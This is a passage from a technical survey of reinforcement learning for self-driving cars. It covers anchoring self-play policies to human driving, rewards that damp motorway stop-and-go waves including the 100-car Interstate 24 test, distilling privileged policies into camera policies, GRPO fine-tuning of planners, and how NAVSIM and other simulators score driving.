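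The 2026 experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues lets us compare the two approaches within one system. The table shows the policy's at-fault collisions when it drives among replayed drivers in the 200 hardest scenes, by number of training scenes.

| Training scenes | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
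| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Varying the training scenes helped far more than anchoring the policy to human data, which could not make up for training on only ten scenes. Beyond 10,000 scenes, though, the rate for self-play alone stopped falling, and adding human data roughly halved it. The human data helped the policy choose among ways of driving that the reward scored equally.

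A developer who already has recordings therefore has little reason to leave them out. Thirty minutes of driving takes much less work than tuning the nine reward terms that Gigaflow needed. The anchor does have drawbacks. The policy leaves the road more often, and it picks up the habits of whoever drove the recorded cars, in this case Waymo's expert drivers in American cities. In the NOMAD experiments, a stronger penalty made the driving more realistic but lowered the success rate, so the developer still has to choose how closely the policy should follow human driving.

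### What replayed drivers cannot test

Much of the evidence for anchoring comes from replays in which other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the policy does. If a recorded driver slowed to let the Waymo car turn left, that driver slows again in the replay, even if the policy has stopped and shows no sign of turning. The policy then benefits from yielding that its own driving did not prompt.

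Replay tests whether a policy can fit in around human movements, but not whether people understand what it is about to do or how they treat it once they have learned its habits. In a replay, a policy can hesitate at every gap without annoying people or teaching them to cut in front of it. Replay may therefore make policies that drive too timidly or too forcefully look better or worse than they would on a street.

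Traffic models such as SMART do respond to the simulated car, but they learned from people reacting to human drivers. People may behave differently when they notice an empty driver's seat.

The studies behind the benchmark, the 30-minute anchor, SPACeR and NOMAD all used simulated drivers instead of people. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how far their results carry over to the road. A direct test could have people in driving simulators meet anchored and unanchored policies at the same junctions without knowing which was which. Researchers could measure collisions and how often people braked hard, misjudged who would go first, or gave up a gap that was theirs to take.

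## Rewarding the traffic as a whole

The policies described so far are rewarded only for their own driving, so a car that holds up others behind it is not penalized for it. Some researchers instead reward an automated car partly for how well the traffic around it moves. Much of this work concerns motorway jams, where a single car can measurably affect the ones behind it.

### How one car can damp a jam

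Traffic jams can form without an accident or roadworks. Traffic researchers attribute these jams to *string instability*, which *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) traces to drivers who brake harder than the driver in front. Suppose dense traffic is moving at 10 m/s and one driver briefly slows by 1 m/s. If each following driver slows by 5% more than the one ahead, the nth car behind slows by 1.05ⁿ m/s, and the 48th has to stop. The stop then travels backwards through the traffic as a *stop-and-go wave*.

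A car can absorb the wave by driving steadily at the average speed of the car ahead. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 20 seconds at 15 m/s and 20 seconds at 5 m/s. If the car behind it holds a constant 10 m/s, the gap between them grows by 100 metres in the fast phase and shrinks by 100 metres in the slow one. Everyone behind the steady car can also drive steadily and save the fuel that repeated acceleration burns. The steady car arrives at most ten seconds later than if it had copied the car ahead, as long as nobody moves into the gap.

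Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested the idea with 21 human drivers on a circular track. After waves formed, one car switched to a hand-written controller. Speed variance fell by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. A single-lane ring is the easiest case, since no other driver can pull into the gap in front of the controlled car.

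### A reward that covers 25 cars

A learned controller needs a reward that makes this worthwhile. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe one for cruise control on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Its fourth version was

r = 1 − c₁ΣEᵢ − c₂a² − c₃I − c₄h

Eᵢ is the fuel that car i burns in one step, and the sum covers the learned car and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The learned car has acceleration a and gap h to the car ahead. I is 1 if the gap is so small or so large that a safety rule takes over, and 0 otherwise. The c's are weights.

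| Version | Reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel and acceleration | Cars crashed to escape further penalties |
| 2 | Adds 1 per step and the penalty I | Still crashed, and most controllers used more fuel |
| 3 | Counts the fuel of all 25 cars, over a longer horizon | No crashes; miles per gallon up 20% overall and 27% for the learned car, which kept the largest gap allowed |
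| 4 | Adds the penalty for the gap | Reasonable gaps; up 23% overall and 27% for the learned car |

Version 1 had the same problem as the blocked car that gains by crashing, because it lost reward on every step it survived. The longer horizon in version 3 matters because the benefits arrive late. The simulated drivers keep a time gap of about 1.24 seconds. If a change in speed passes from car to car at that interval, it takes about 30 seconds, or 300 steps, to reach the last of the 24 cars. A reward 300 steps ahead counts for 5% of its value with γ = 0.99 and 74% with γ = 0.999.

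The team also had to simplify its fuel model. A realistic model has jumps at gear changes, and an optimiser can exploit them by surging in a way that suits one particular car. In the smoothed model, steady driving uses the least fuel.

This reward gives the car no credit for arriving. The car's own fuel use is one of 25 terms, and fuel use per mile falls when everyone drives slower. In simulated free-flowing traffic, one candidate controller lowered the average speed from 72 to 56 mph, which cut fuel use per mile by 25%. The designers responded by training two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above, where there are fewer waves to damp.

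### From rings to junctions

The first learned controllers drove on simulated rings. In *Flow* (2017), cars with learned controllers made up 5% to 10% of the traffic on single-lane roads, multi-lane roads and intersections, and raised the average speed of all vehicles by at least 40% over human driving. On a single-lane road, a small neural network that observed only part of the traffic eliminated stop-and-go waves. A car-following formula simulated the human drivers, so these gains depend on how well it matches real people. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) moved closer to real traffic by training on recorded vehicle trajectories.

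Jang and colleagues also describe a simulation of Interstate 210 in California, in which a 5 m/s speed limit downstream set off the waves. When learned controllers drove 10% of the cars, average fuel use fell by 25% with no loss of throughput. Each controller observed only its own car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

An automated car helps traffic at a junction by choosing when to go. In *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a central controller learns when connected cars should give up their right of way. Suppose one of them stops on a main road for 4 seconds and lets out three cars that would each have waited another 10 seconds. If two cars are behind it, yielding adds 12 seconds of waiting in total and saves 30, but with eight behind it, yielding adds 36 seconds and is no longer worthwhile.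 In simulations with synthetic and real traffic data, the learned controller outperformed an advanced traffic-signal controller over a wide range of conditions.

*Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (2023) removes the signals from simulated copies of real, complex intersections and uses automated cars to regulate the other traffic. An automated car that waits at the entrance also holds back the cars behind it. This control becomes less precise when automated cars are rare. If one car in 20 is automated, an average of 19 human drivers arrive between one automated car and the next, and nothing regulates them once the automated car ahead of them has gone.

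Both designs also depend on people understanding what the automated car is doing. A driver on a side road may not trust a main-road car that stops for no visible reason, which is why it was a fault when the Tartu policies gave way on the main road.

### Weighing the neighbours' reward

A less drastic approach keeps each driver's own reward and adds some of its neighbours'. CoPO, or coordinated policy optimisation, comes from *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021). Driver i trains on

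cos φ · rᵢ + sin φ · r_N

where rᵢ is its own reward and r_N is the average reward of the drivers near it. The angle φ, called the *local coordination factor*, is 0° for a selfish driver and 90° for one that cares only about its neighbours. Suppose forcing a merge earns the driver 0.25 and costs its neighbours 0.30 on average. At 0° the merge is worth 0.25, and at 45° it is worth −0.04, so the driver learns to wait. The balance tips at about 40°.

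The algorithm learns how to distribute the angles, so the designers do not have to pick one. The simulator draws each driver's angle from a normal distribution, and the algorithm trains three value networks, which predict the returns of the driver, its neighbourhood and the whole population. After each round of policy updates, it adjusts the mean and spread of the distribution to raise the population's reward. Training thus finds how considerate drivers should be for traffic to flow well. However, this result applies to a population that learned together, and a considerate driver among less considerate people may wait longer.

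### The Nashville test

The largest road test of these ideas took place on Interstate 24 from 14 to 18 November 2022, with 100 cars. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole system. The 97 Nissan Rogues ran the learned controller, and the few Toyotas used a different one. Hired drivers steered the cars.

The training data came from one instrumented car that had driven the same motorway. The team used 60 of its recorded trips, which covered 8.8 hours and 772 km. In the simulator, a lead car replays a recorded trip, the learned car follows it, and 24 IDM cars follow the learned car. The IDM settings make traffic waves grow. The team trained the controller with PPO on this single lane.

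During the early simulations, a *safety wrapper* overrode the network whenever the gap fell below

h_min = 6 · [ v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead ]

with speeds in metres per second. The terms that inflate the car's speed v keep the limit above zero when both cars travel equally fast. At 30 m/s it comes to 30 metres, or one second of driving. Below the limit the car braked at 3 m/s². If the gap exceeded 120 metres or six seconds, whichever was larger, it had to accelerate.

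In the Nissans, the network instead adjusted the factory-fitted cruise control, choosing a maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds) every tenth of a second. The cruise control still measured the distance ahead and did the braking. The network's only input about that distance was whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres. Drivers had complained of uncomfortable changes, so the software also kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed. A central server sent suggested target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old.

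Before the test, the team simulated the controller with one automated car in 25:

| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Vehicles getting through | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | −23% | +3% | −2% |
| Bottleneck | −3% | +15% | +9% |

In another simulation, based on a congested trip on Interstate 24, miles per gallon rose by 9.1%.

There is no equally clear figure for the road, because nobody knows how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controlled cars. Traffic varied too much between days for a direct comparison, and Tuesday, the day without those cars, had bad weather. Jang and colleagues instead used 276 roadside cameras to track all the vehicles on about four miles of motorway, and compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active controlled car. Those close behind drove more slowly and steadily and burned less fuel. On Friday,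 among vehicles travelling below 23 m/s, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

Damping would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. Congestion packs cars together, so a vehicle in slow traffic is likely to be close behind a controlled car whatever that car does. The fuel figures are also rates over time, and a slower car burns less fuel per second even if it burns no less per mile. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

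Lee and colleagues followed individual waves, including one that shrank as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive ones did, and shrank again when it met more active cars. The cars did not remove every wave, and Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to do so. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that one car in one of the four lanes made speeds more even during the same test. Its controller was hand-written, so the result is stronger evidence for the principle of damping than for the learned policy.

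### What carries over to city streets

For urban driving, the Nashville test mainly shows that a policy trained on a few hours of recordings in a very simple simulator can run on nearly 100 ordinary cars among human drivers. The policy controlled speed in a lane, with no turns, pedestrians or traffic lights, and a person at the wheel handled everything else. On city streets, signals cause much of the stopping, and cars that keep a steady gap must still stop at red lights. A gap of up to 100 metres, as in the earlier example, could also extend back across the previous junction.

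The urban equivalent is to approach a red light slowly enough to arrive on green. *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) tested this with a real car responding to a corridor with traffic lights and mixed traffic. The car used less fuel when it could communicate over a longer range. Even when it drove like a human, it saved fuel if connected automated cars were ahead, because they changed how it encountered the lights. The controller was not learned, but learned control has been tested at a roundabout on a scaled-down track. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) found that adding random noise to observations and actions during training cut travel time there by 5% compared with training without noise.

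A reward for city traffic would also have to account for bus passengers and pedestrians. An average over vehicles gives a full bus the same weight as a car with one occupant, and gives no weight to a pedestrian waiting to cross. A policy trained on that average would have a reason not to stop for the pedestrian.

### Cut-ins and who pays

On a road with several lanes, other drivers can move into the gap that the controller leaves. The automated car then has to drop back to open another, and each cut-in may cause braking. Ten cut-ins at 10 m/s delay it by only about 20 seconds, since each car that moves in takes up about 20 metres. The effect on damping is harder to judge. Designers have responded with the gap penalty in the reward, and *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds lane changes, calibrated on real data, to the single-lane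 simulator. The car tested by Hayat and colleagues is better evidence than simulation, since it had an effect in real traffic where other drivers were free to cut in.

The other objection is that the owner pays for a benefit that mostly goes to strangers. The owner does gain in simulation, where the learned car's fuel economy rose by 27%, more than the group average. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) likewise found that a car with a controller that was not learned used less energy when it took account of the traffic behind it. But the 24 cars behind the learned car gained nearly 20% without buying anything, so most of the saving goes to other drivers. An operator with many cars on the same roads would keep more of the benefit, because its own cars would often be the ones following.

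Owners would also have to leave the system switched on. In Nashville, the hired drivers had instructions to use it, but the controllers were active only 38% of the time on the Wednesday and 78% on the Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and to more reliable traffic information.

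## Giving the policy cameras and fine-tuning imitators with rewards

Most of the policies described so far received the true positions of nearby road users, because realistic camera images are slow to generate. In June 2026, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* introduced Gigapixel, a simulator that draws each driver's view as plain boxes and lines and runs at about 50,000 steps a second on one graphics card. At that speed, 25 billion steps take about six days. They would take about 16 years in HUGSIM, which is roughly a thousand times slower because its images are realistic.

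The larger network also increases the compute needed. Gigapixel's privileged policy has 2.7 million parameters, while DrivoR, the camera planner trained from it, has about 40 million, and the whole network must run at every step of practice.

Developers can avoid the problem by running separate perception software and giving its estimates to the privileged policy, as Xiaomi did when it drove DriveRL on real roads. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this solves a harder problem than necessary. Their self-play policy condenses the list of nearby road users into 64 numbers, and many different lists give the same 64, so a camera network that predicts those numbers does not need to locate every parked car exactly.

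### Copying a privileged policy

The most common method is distillation, in which a camera policy learns to imitate a privileged one. *DriveZero* does this without rendering any images. It uses about 100,000 moments from nuPlan's recordings, each with camera images and the true positions of everyone on the road. The privileged policy, DriveRL, starts from those positions and drives for four simulated seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The camera policy receives the images and learns to predict DriveRL's path.

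There may be several good paths, so the camera policy proposes 64 and training corrects only the closest one:

L = minₘ distance( τ̂ₘ , τ )

Here τ is DriveRL's path and τ̂ₘ is proposal m. If training corrected all 64 proposals, they would drift towards an average, and averaging a path that passes a parked van on the left with one that stops behind it gives a path into the van. A second part of the network predicts each proposal's score on NAVSIM, the benchmark of four-second plans, and the car follows the proposal with the highest predicted score.

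DriveZero scored 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM, the same as the recorded human drivers, and 95.3 after training on another 237,000 simulated scenes. The better version's lead comes entirely from progress, where it scored 92.5 and the humans 87.5. The humans scored 100 for avoiding collisions, for staying on the road and for time to collision, while DriveZero scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. Xiaomi's researchers show scenes in which the human driver hesitated on a clear road, so some of the extra progress may be harmless. But the network also trained on the benchmark's own sub-scores, an advantage the human drivers didn't have.

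In a comparison with a smaller image network, the camera policy did no better copying DriveRL (93.6) than copying human drivers (93.9). The score rose to 94.4 when DriveRL also drove the same scenes with different destinations. Human recordings can't provide these extra examples, because each driver took only one route. The gain over human data is half a point on a benchmark where the leading systems are close together.

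DriveZero's camera policy learns only by copying from recorded moments, so it never experiences the results of its own mistakes. Gigapixel addresses this with a version of DAgger in which the camera policy drives every vehicle in the simulator. At each step, the simulator copies the scene, the privileged policy drives all the cars onward in the copy, and the resulting paths become the camera policy's targets. The camera policy therefore learns to recover from positions it reached itself. In a test with a small network, this method reached a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning on the same images.

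The policy can then drive in a world of boxes, but it has never had a photograph as input. The researchers pair real camera images with Gigapixel's drawing of the same scene. They freeze the part of the network that plans and retrain only the part that processes images, so that a photograph produces the same internal features E as the drawing:

L = L_plan + λ · ‖ E_real − E_drawn ‖²

L_plan measures the difference between the planned paths, and λ is a weight. On HUGSIM, the simulator of reconstructed streets, a version of DrivoR that outputs a single path scored 33.2 out of 100 with this method. It scored 18.5 without the feature-matching term, and 15.8 when the researchers also let the planning part change.

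In the same experiment, closed-loop practice raised the policy's score. With identical adaptation to photographs, the policy scored 18.6 after only copying recorded driving, 30.1 after practising among replayed cars, and 33.2 after practising among copies of itself. Most of the gain therefore comes from learning to recover from its own mistakes, and a smaller part from interacting with other learners.

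Gigapixel's best model still scored lower than a purely imitative DrivoR (21.6 against 32.5) on HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash. The researchers found that the imitator drives fast and so outruns its attackers, while their policy yields and gets stuck. Over the whole test, the imitator collided at an average of 5.3 m/s and their policy at 2.0 m/s, so the lower score may not mean worse driving.

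### Keeping the planner and replacing its inputs

TerraTransfer does not train a new driver. It takes a policy trained by self-play in TerraZero, freezes the part that decides, and replaces the parts that processed roads and neighbours with a network that processes images. The image network starts from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled pictures. Training uses 1.83 million recorded moments, or about 51 hours, each with an image and the true scene, and minimises

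L = D(π_T ‖ π_S) + 0.5 · (1/B²) Σᵢⱼ (Sᵢⱼ − Ŝᵢⱼ)²

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actions of the original policy, π_T, and those of the camera policy, π_S. The second term compares two tables of similarities between scenes in a batch of B. Ŝᵢⱼ is the similarity of scenes i and j in the original policy's features, and Sᵢⱼ is their similarity in the camera policy's features. The camera policy need not reproduce the original features exactly, as long as it treats the same scenes as alike. Xiong and colleagues compare only the main directions in which the features vary, because nine directions for roads and 13 for neighbours account for 80% of the variation.

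On 88 HUGSIM scenes, the camera policy scored 49.0, compared with 52.0 for the original privileged policy and 45.2 for the best published imitation-based system. More training data helped, but unevenly: the camera policy scored 46.1, 44.5 and 49.0 when trained on 60%, 80% and 100% of the recorded moments. Its lead of about four points over the imitation-based system is therefore not large compared with this variation.

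The alignment took ten hours on eight graphics cards, after four days of self-play on 16, and the same frozen planner can be used with different cars and cameras. The gaps in the planner's training carry over too. Xiong and colleagues list brake lights and hand signals, which the boxes leave out, along with too little exposure to pedestrians and cyclists and incomplete support for junctions with traffic lights. These gaps all matter more in a city than on a motorway.

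### When the teacher knows what the camera cannot show

A more basic weakness of distillation is that the privileged policy doesn't show the camera policy how to be cautious about hazards hidden from the camera. Suppose a parked van hides the entrance to a side street, and one time in 50 a cyclist is about to ride out from behind it. The privileged policy knows when the cyclist is there, so it brakes that time and drives past at full speed the other 49. The camera image is the same every time, so the camera policy's best imitation is to brake with a probability of 2%. A sensible driver would slow down a little every time, but the privileged policy never does, so the camera policy won't learn to do so even with more data.

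In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) deleted nearby road users one at a time from 16 simulated scenes, 88,000 deletions in all, and measured whether each deletion changed a policy's tendency to brake. A privileged policy reacted even to road users that were completely hidden from the car. A policy trained on camera views reacted less as more of a road user was hidden, and not at all when none of it was visible.

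Both policies also drove up to blind corners. When a car was hidden behind the corner, the camera policy approached more slowly than the privileged policy, so it was further away when the car appeared. At similar corners with nothing behind them, the privileged policy accelerated because its inputs showed they were empty, while the camera policy stayed cautious. Copying the privileged policy would teach a camera policy to speed up at some blind corners for no reason it could observe.

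### Self-play on simplified camera images

Pictura, published in July 2026, trains the policy on camera views from the start. Its simulator renders the view from four cameras on each car at 96 by 54 pixels, with road users as coloured boxes, traffic lights as discs, and walls that block the view. Rendering runs on the same processors as the network and takes about a tenth of the training time, and the simulator reaches 500,000 steps a second on one graphics card. Yin and colleagues trained a policy called Alberti this way for 50 billion steps, using PPO and no privileged teacher.

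They compared Alberti with two policies that received lists of true positions. One had the full list, and the other lacked information that a single image cannot give, such as the speeds of other cars. The first four rows come from CARLA's towns, where all three policies trained, and the last three come from Waymo's street layouts, which the simulator redrew.

| | Full list | Reduced list | Camera views (Alberti) |
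|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA: at-fault collision rate | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| CARLA: left the road | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| CARLA: ran a red light | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| CARLA: kilometres per infraction | 33.5 | 27.0 | 11.6 |
| Waymo layouts: at-fault collision rate | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Waymo layouts: left the road | 6.7% | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Waymo layouts: reached goal | 72% | 59% | 86% |

In familiar towns, Alberti ran about six times as many red lights as the others. A distant traffic light covers only a few pixels at this resolution, whereas the lists include its colour. On unfamiliar streets, Alberti did best on every measure. Yin and colleagues explain that lane widths and spacings differ numerically between CARLA and Waymo's maps, but a drawing of a street looks much the same in either. However, the Waymo layouts had no traffic lights, so Alberti's worst fault, running red lights,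 could not affect that result. Alberti was still improving at 50 billion steps, particularly in the number of goals it reached.

Alberti has only driven using drawn images. *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, November 2026) extended the approach to realistic ones. The policy first trained by self-play on drawn views for 60 billion steps, or about 5 million hours of driving, which took about eight hours on 260 graphics cards. It then trained for another 342 million steps, three quarters of them alone among traffic replayed from recordings and the rest still in self-play.

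The table shows the policy's scores after each stage, when it drove using rendered images. AlpaSim is NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator of reconstructed drives. Its two sets of scenes come from different recordings.

| Training | AlpaSim, PAI scenes | AlpaSim, nuPlan scenes | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 billion steps of self-play | 61.1 | 83.9 | 75.7 |
| 342 million more, mostly in replayed traffic | 89.3 | 96.2 | 71.2 |

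The extra training made up less than 1% of the total and added 28 points on the PAI scenes. It used the training scenes of the same two sets, AlpaSim's own steering controller, and a penalty for leaving the corridor that the benchmark requires cars to stay in. Replayed cars also run into a policy that brakes more than the recorded driver did, and self-play had not prepared the policy for this. Much of the gain therefore came from adapting to the test conditions. On HUGSIM, which was not part of this training, the score fell by 4.5 points.

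To switch the policy to realistic images, the researchers had it drive through AlpaSim's reconstructed streets and stored each camera view with a drawing of the same moment, which they call its raster twin. As in TerraTransfer, they froze the planner and trained a network based on DINOv3 to produce the same features from the camera view that the planner had received from the drawing. Two more terms in the objective match the actions and the value predictions, but they added little. Feature matching alone gave a score of 84.0 on the PAI scenes, against 84.2 for all three terms together, and leaving it out lowered the score by 15.9 points.

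Yin and colleagues also converted a policy trained on lists of true positions to cameras in the same way. In simulation it did slightly better than the policy trained on drawings, scoring 90.9 against 88.8 on the PAI scenes. After conversion it kept 66% of its score, while the policy trained on drawings kept 95%. This is the best evidence for training on images from the start, because both policies used the same recordings and training method. However, the list-based policy's features were of a different kind, and may be harder to match from an image for reasons other than hidden road users.

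The conversion needs little camera data. Argus scored 80.1 on the PAI scenes after training on 2.2 hours of reconstructed views, 82.9 with twice as much and 83.9 with all 8.7 hours from that source. The best imitation-trained planner in the comparison scored 78.4 after training on 1,800 hours of human driving. Argus+, a version with a larger image network, scored 87.3 but did slightly worse than Argus on HUGSIM.

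Those hours have to come with labelled boxes and maps. The labels for the reconstructed scenes left out the state of traffic lights, so the drawings showed every light as unlit. Photographs of red and green lights therefore had the same target, and this stage did not teach the camera network to tell them apart. The training views also came from the same software as AlpaSim's test images, and Yin and colleagues have not yet tested Argus on images from a car's own cameras while it drives.

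HUGSIM allows a rough comparison of the systems, although they used two versions of the test whose scores are not comparable. The Argus paper tests its own policy on both versions and takes the other scores from the original papers.

| System | What the camera policy learned from | HUGSIM, 345 scenes | HUGSIM, 88 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | Human driving | 35.7 | – |
| Gigapixel | A privileged policy, while driving in a world of boxes | 38.5 | – |
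| DriveZero | A privileged policy, on recorded moments | 39.4 | – |
| DriveZero with simulated scenes | The same, with 237,000 more scenes | 46.6 | – |
| TerraTransfer | Matching a frozen planner trained on lists | – | 49.0 |
| Argus | Matching a frozen planner trained on drawings | 54.1 | 62.1 |

Argus leads under both versions. Its planner also trained for longer than Gigapixel's teacher and partly in replayed traffic, so the table alone can't show how much of the lead comes from using images throughout.

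### Practising in reconstructed streets

The remaining approach uses realistic images despite the computation they require, and gives the policy less practice. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a camera policy trained to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving. They chose 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic from the recordings and rebuilt each one with the technique that HUGSIM uses. The policy practised in 3,968 of these scenes and was tested in the other 337.

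The reward consists only of penalties:

r = r_moving + r_static + r_position + r_heading

The penalties apply when the car hits another road user, hits a fixed object, strays too far from the human driver's path, or points too far from its direction. Any of these events ends the drive, partly because the reconstructed images deteriorate afterward. The reward has no term for progress, like the one in Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* from 2022, and imitation keeps the car moving instead. Training alternates between PPO and further imitation of human driving. The table gives the results for different mixtures of the two.

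| Reinforcement steps : imitation steps | Collision ratio | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 m |
| 2 : 1 | 0.137 | 0.274 m |
| 4 : 1 | 0.089 | 0.257 m |
| 8 : 1 | 0.125 | 0.323 m |
| Reinforcement only | 0.143 | 0.345 m |

The best mixture, 4 : 1, cut collisions by about 60% and kept the car almost as close to the human path as imitation did. Over the 337 test scenes, the collision ratios correspond to about 77 collisions for imitation, 30 for the 4 : 1 mixture and 42 for the 8 : 1 mixture. Rewards clearly helped, but the exact best ratio remains uncertain.

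To make up for sparse penalties, Gao and colleagues added terms to PPO's usual objective that act on all possible actions at once. If the car hits something ahead, training shifts probability from faster actions to slower ones. If it hits something on its left, training shifts probability towards steering right. Without these terms, the collision ratio was 0.249, no better than with imitation alone.

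In RAD, other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the policy can learn to avoid them but not to negotiate with them. RAD also penalizes leaving the human driver's path, which discourages some good driving, such as overtaking a stopped van that the human waited behind. Its training method follows the same logic as Waymo's, which did not need realistic images.

### Rewarding the better half of a group of plans

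Rebuilding thousands of streets is expensive, and many developers fine-tune imitators on single plans instead. A common method is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which became popular for training language models. The planner produces several plans for the same scene, a formula scores each of them, and training makes the plans that beat the group's average more likely. In its usual form, the advantage of plan i is

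Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ the group's average score and σ the standard deviation. The group average does the job of PPO's value network, so there is no second network to train. For four invented plans for one left turn, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.41:

| Plan | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Turns smoothly after the oncoming car | 1.0 | +0.74 |
| Turns after it, with harsh braking | 0.9 | +0.49 |
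| Waits for a later gap | 0.9 | +0.49 |
| Turns across its path | 0 | −1.72 |

If all four plans score the same, every advantage is zero and the scene has no effect on the planner, whether the plans are all good or all crash. Dividing by σ also magnifies small differences. Four plans that score 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93 have advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference of one hundredth in comfort can change the planner about as much as a crash did in the first example.

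A good imitator produces mostly good plans, so GRPO has less to correct. The table shows the NAVSIM scores of three camera planners before and after fine-tuning. AutoVLA builds on a model trained on images and text. The other two are EponaV2 and its successor, which *EponaX* (2026) describes. The successor, from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, learned from 35,000 hours of driving video, partly by predicting what the cameras would show next.

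| Planner | Before | After | Gain | Share of the gap to human drivers (94.8) closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 80.5 | 89.1 | 8.6 | 60% |
| EponaV2 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 19% |
| EponaX | 91.9 | 92.5 | 0.6 | 21% |

The gains shrink as the starting score rises, and AutoVLA gained more than the other two even relative to its room for improvement. Three planners with different designs and rewards are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that GRPO mostly removes the obvious failures of a weak imitator. EponaX scored 2.8 points higher before fine-tuning than AutoVLA did after it, so better imitation did more for EponaX than rewards did.

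EponaX's reward combines progress, comfort and closeness to the recorded trajectory. It has no term for collisions, leaving the road or right of way, so it relies on the recorded driver having handled these correctly. A plan close to a safe path is usually safe, but not always. If the driver stopped two metres short of a pedestrian, a plan that ends two and a half metres further on is still close to the recording and makes more progress, but it hits the pedestrian. A plan that safely passes a parked van on a different line from the driver's loses reward. Rewarding closeness to the recording also pulls the planner back towards imitation, which may be another reason why the gain was small.

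Scoring single plans also doesn't address compounding errors. Closed-loop fine-tuning does, and it can help a weak planner a great deal. Yin and colleagues list scores on AlpaSim's PAI scenes for a camera planner called LTFv6. It scored 26.5 after imitation and 41.8 after closed-loop practice with corrections from a self-play policy, a method called OPTED. The higher score is still about half of Argus's, though AlpaSim's scoring rules changed slightly between the two tests.

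In a December 2025 post, Waymo says it improves a driving model through closed-loop reinforcement learning in its simulator, while another model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. The post is Waymo's description of its own methods, not an experiment, so it can't show how much the rewards add to what the model learned from human driving.

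## Testing the policy in simulation

The camera planners' scores come from NAVSIM, HUGSIM and AlpaSim, and those of the policies before them mostly from nuPlan, CARLA and Waymax. These tests differ in how long the policy drives, how the other road users move and which mistakes count, so the same policy can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

| Test | What the policy does | Other road users |
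|---|---|---|
| Distance from a recording | Proposes a path but never drives it | Do not affect the result |
| NAVSIM v1 | Commits to one plan for 4 seconds | Replay their recorded movements |
| nuPlan, replay | Drives for 15 seconds, replanning ten times a second | Replay their recorded movements |
| nuPlan, IDM | The same | Vehicles follow IDM; pedestrians and cyclists replay |
| CARLA | Drives whole routes, often for minutes | Follow hand-written rules and react |
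| AlpaSim | Drives for about 5 or 20 seconds from reconstructed camera images | Replay their recorded movements |

### Scoring a plan against a recording

The simplest test measures how far a planned path lies from the one the human driver took. It needs no simulator, but it penalises good plans that differ from the human's. It can also be very easy to do well on. According to *NAVSIM*, about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, involve simple straight driving, and a network that received only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, matched the best planners on distance from the human's path. In the nuPlan competition, Karnchanachari and colleagues found that most planners scored 0.80 to 0.85 on a test of this kind and 0.65 to 0.70 when they had to drive the car in simulation.

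NAVSIM scores the outcome of a four-second plan instead. A simulated controller steers the car along the planned path while other road users move as they did in the recording, and a program checks for crashes and other faults. The developers also removed the easy scenes. A car that simply holds its speed and direction scored 79 on the original data, where human drivers scored 91. On the remaining scenes, it scored 22 and the humans scored 95.

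The developers also ran 151 planners on nuPlan, and NAVSIM's score predicted the results of 15-second drives better than distance from the recording did. The score still doesn't capture errors that build up over a longer drive.

### The NAVSIM score by hand

For each scene, NAVSIM v1 calculates

score = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for hitting a stationary object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP is progress along the route. TTC, for time to collision, drops to 0 if at any moment the car would hit someone within a set time at its current speed and heading. C measures whether acceleration and jerk stay within comfort limits.

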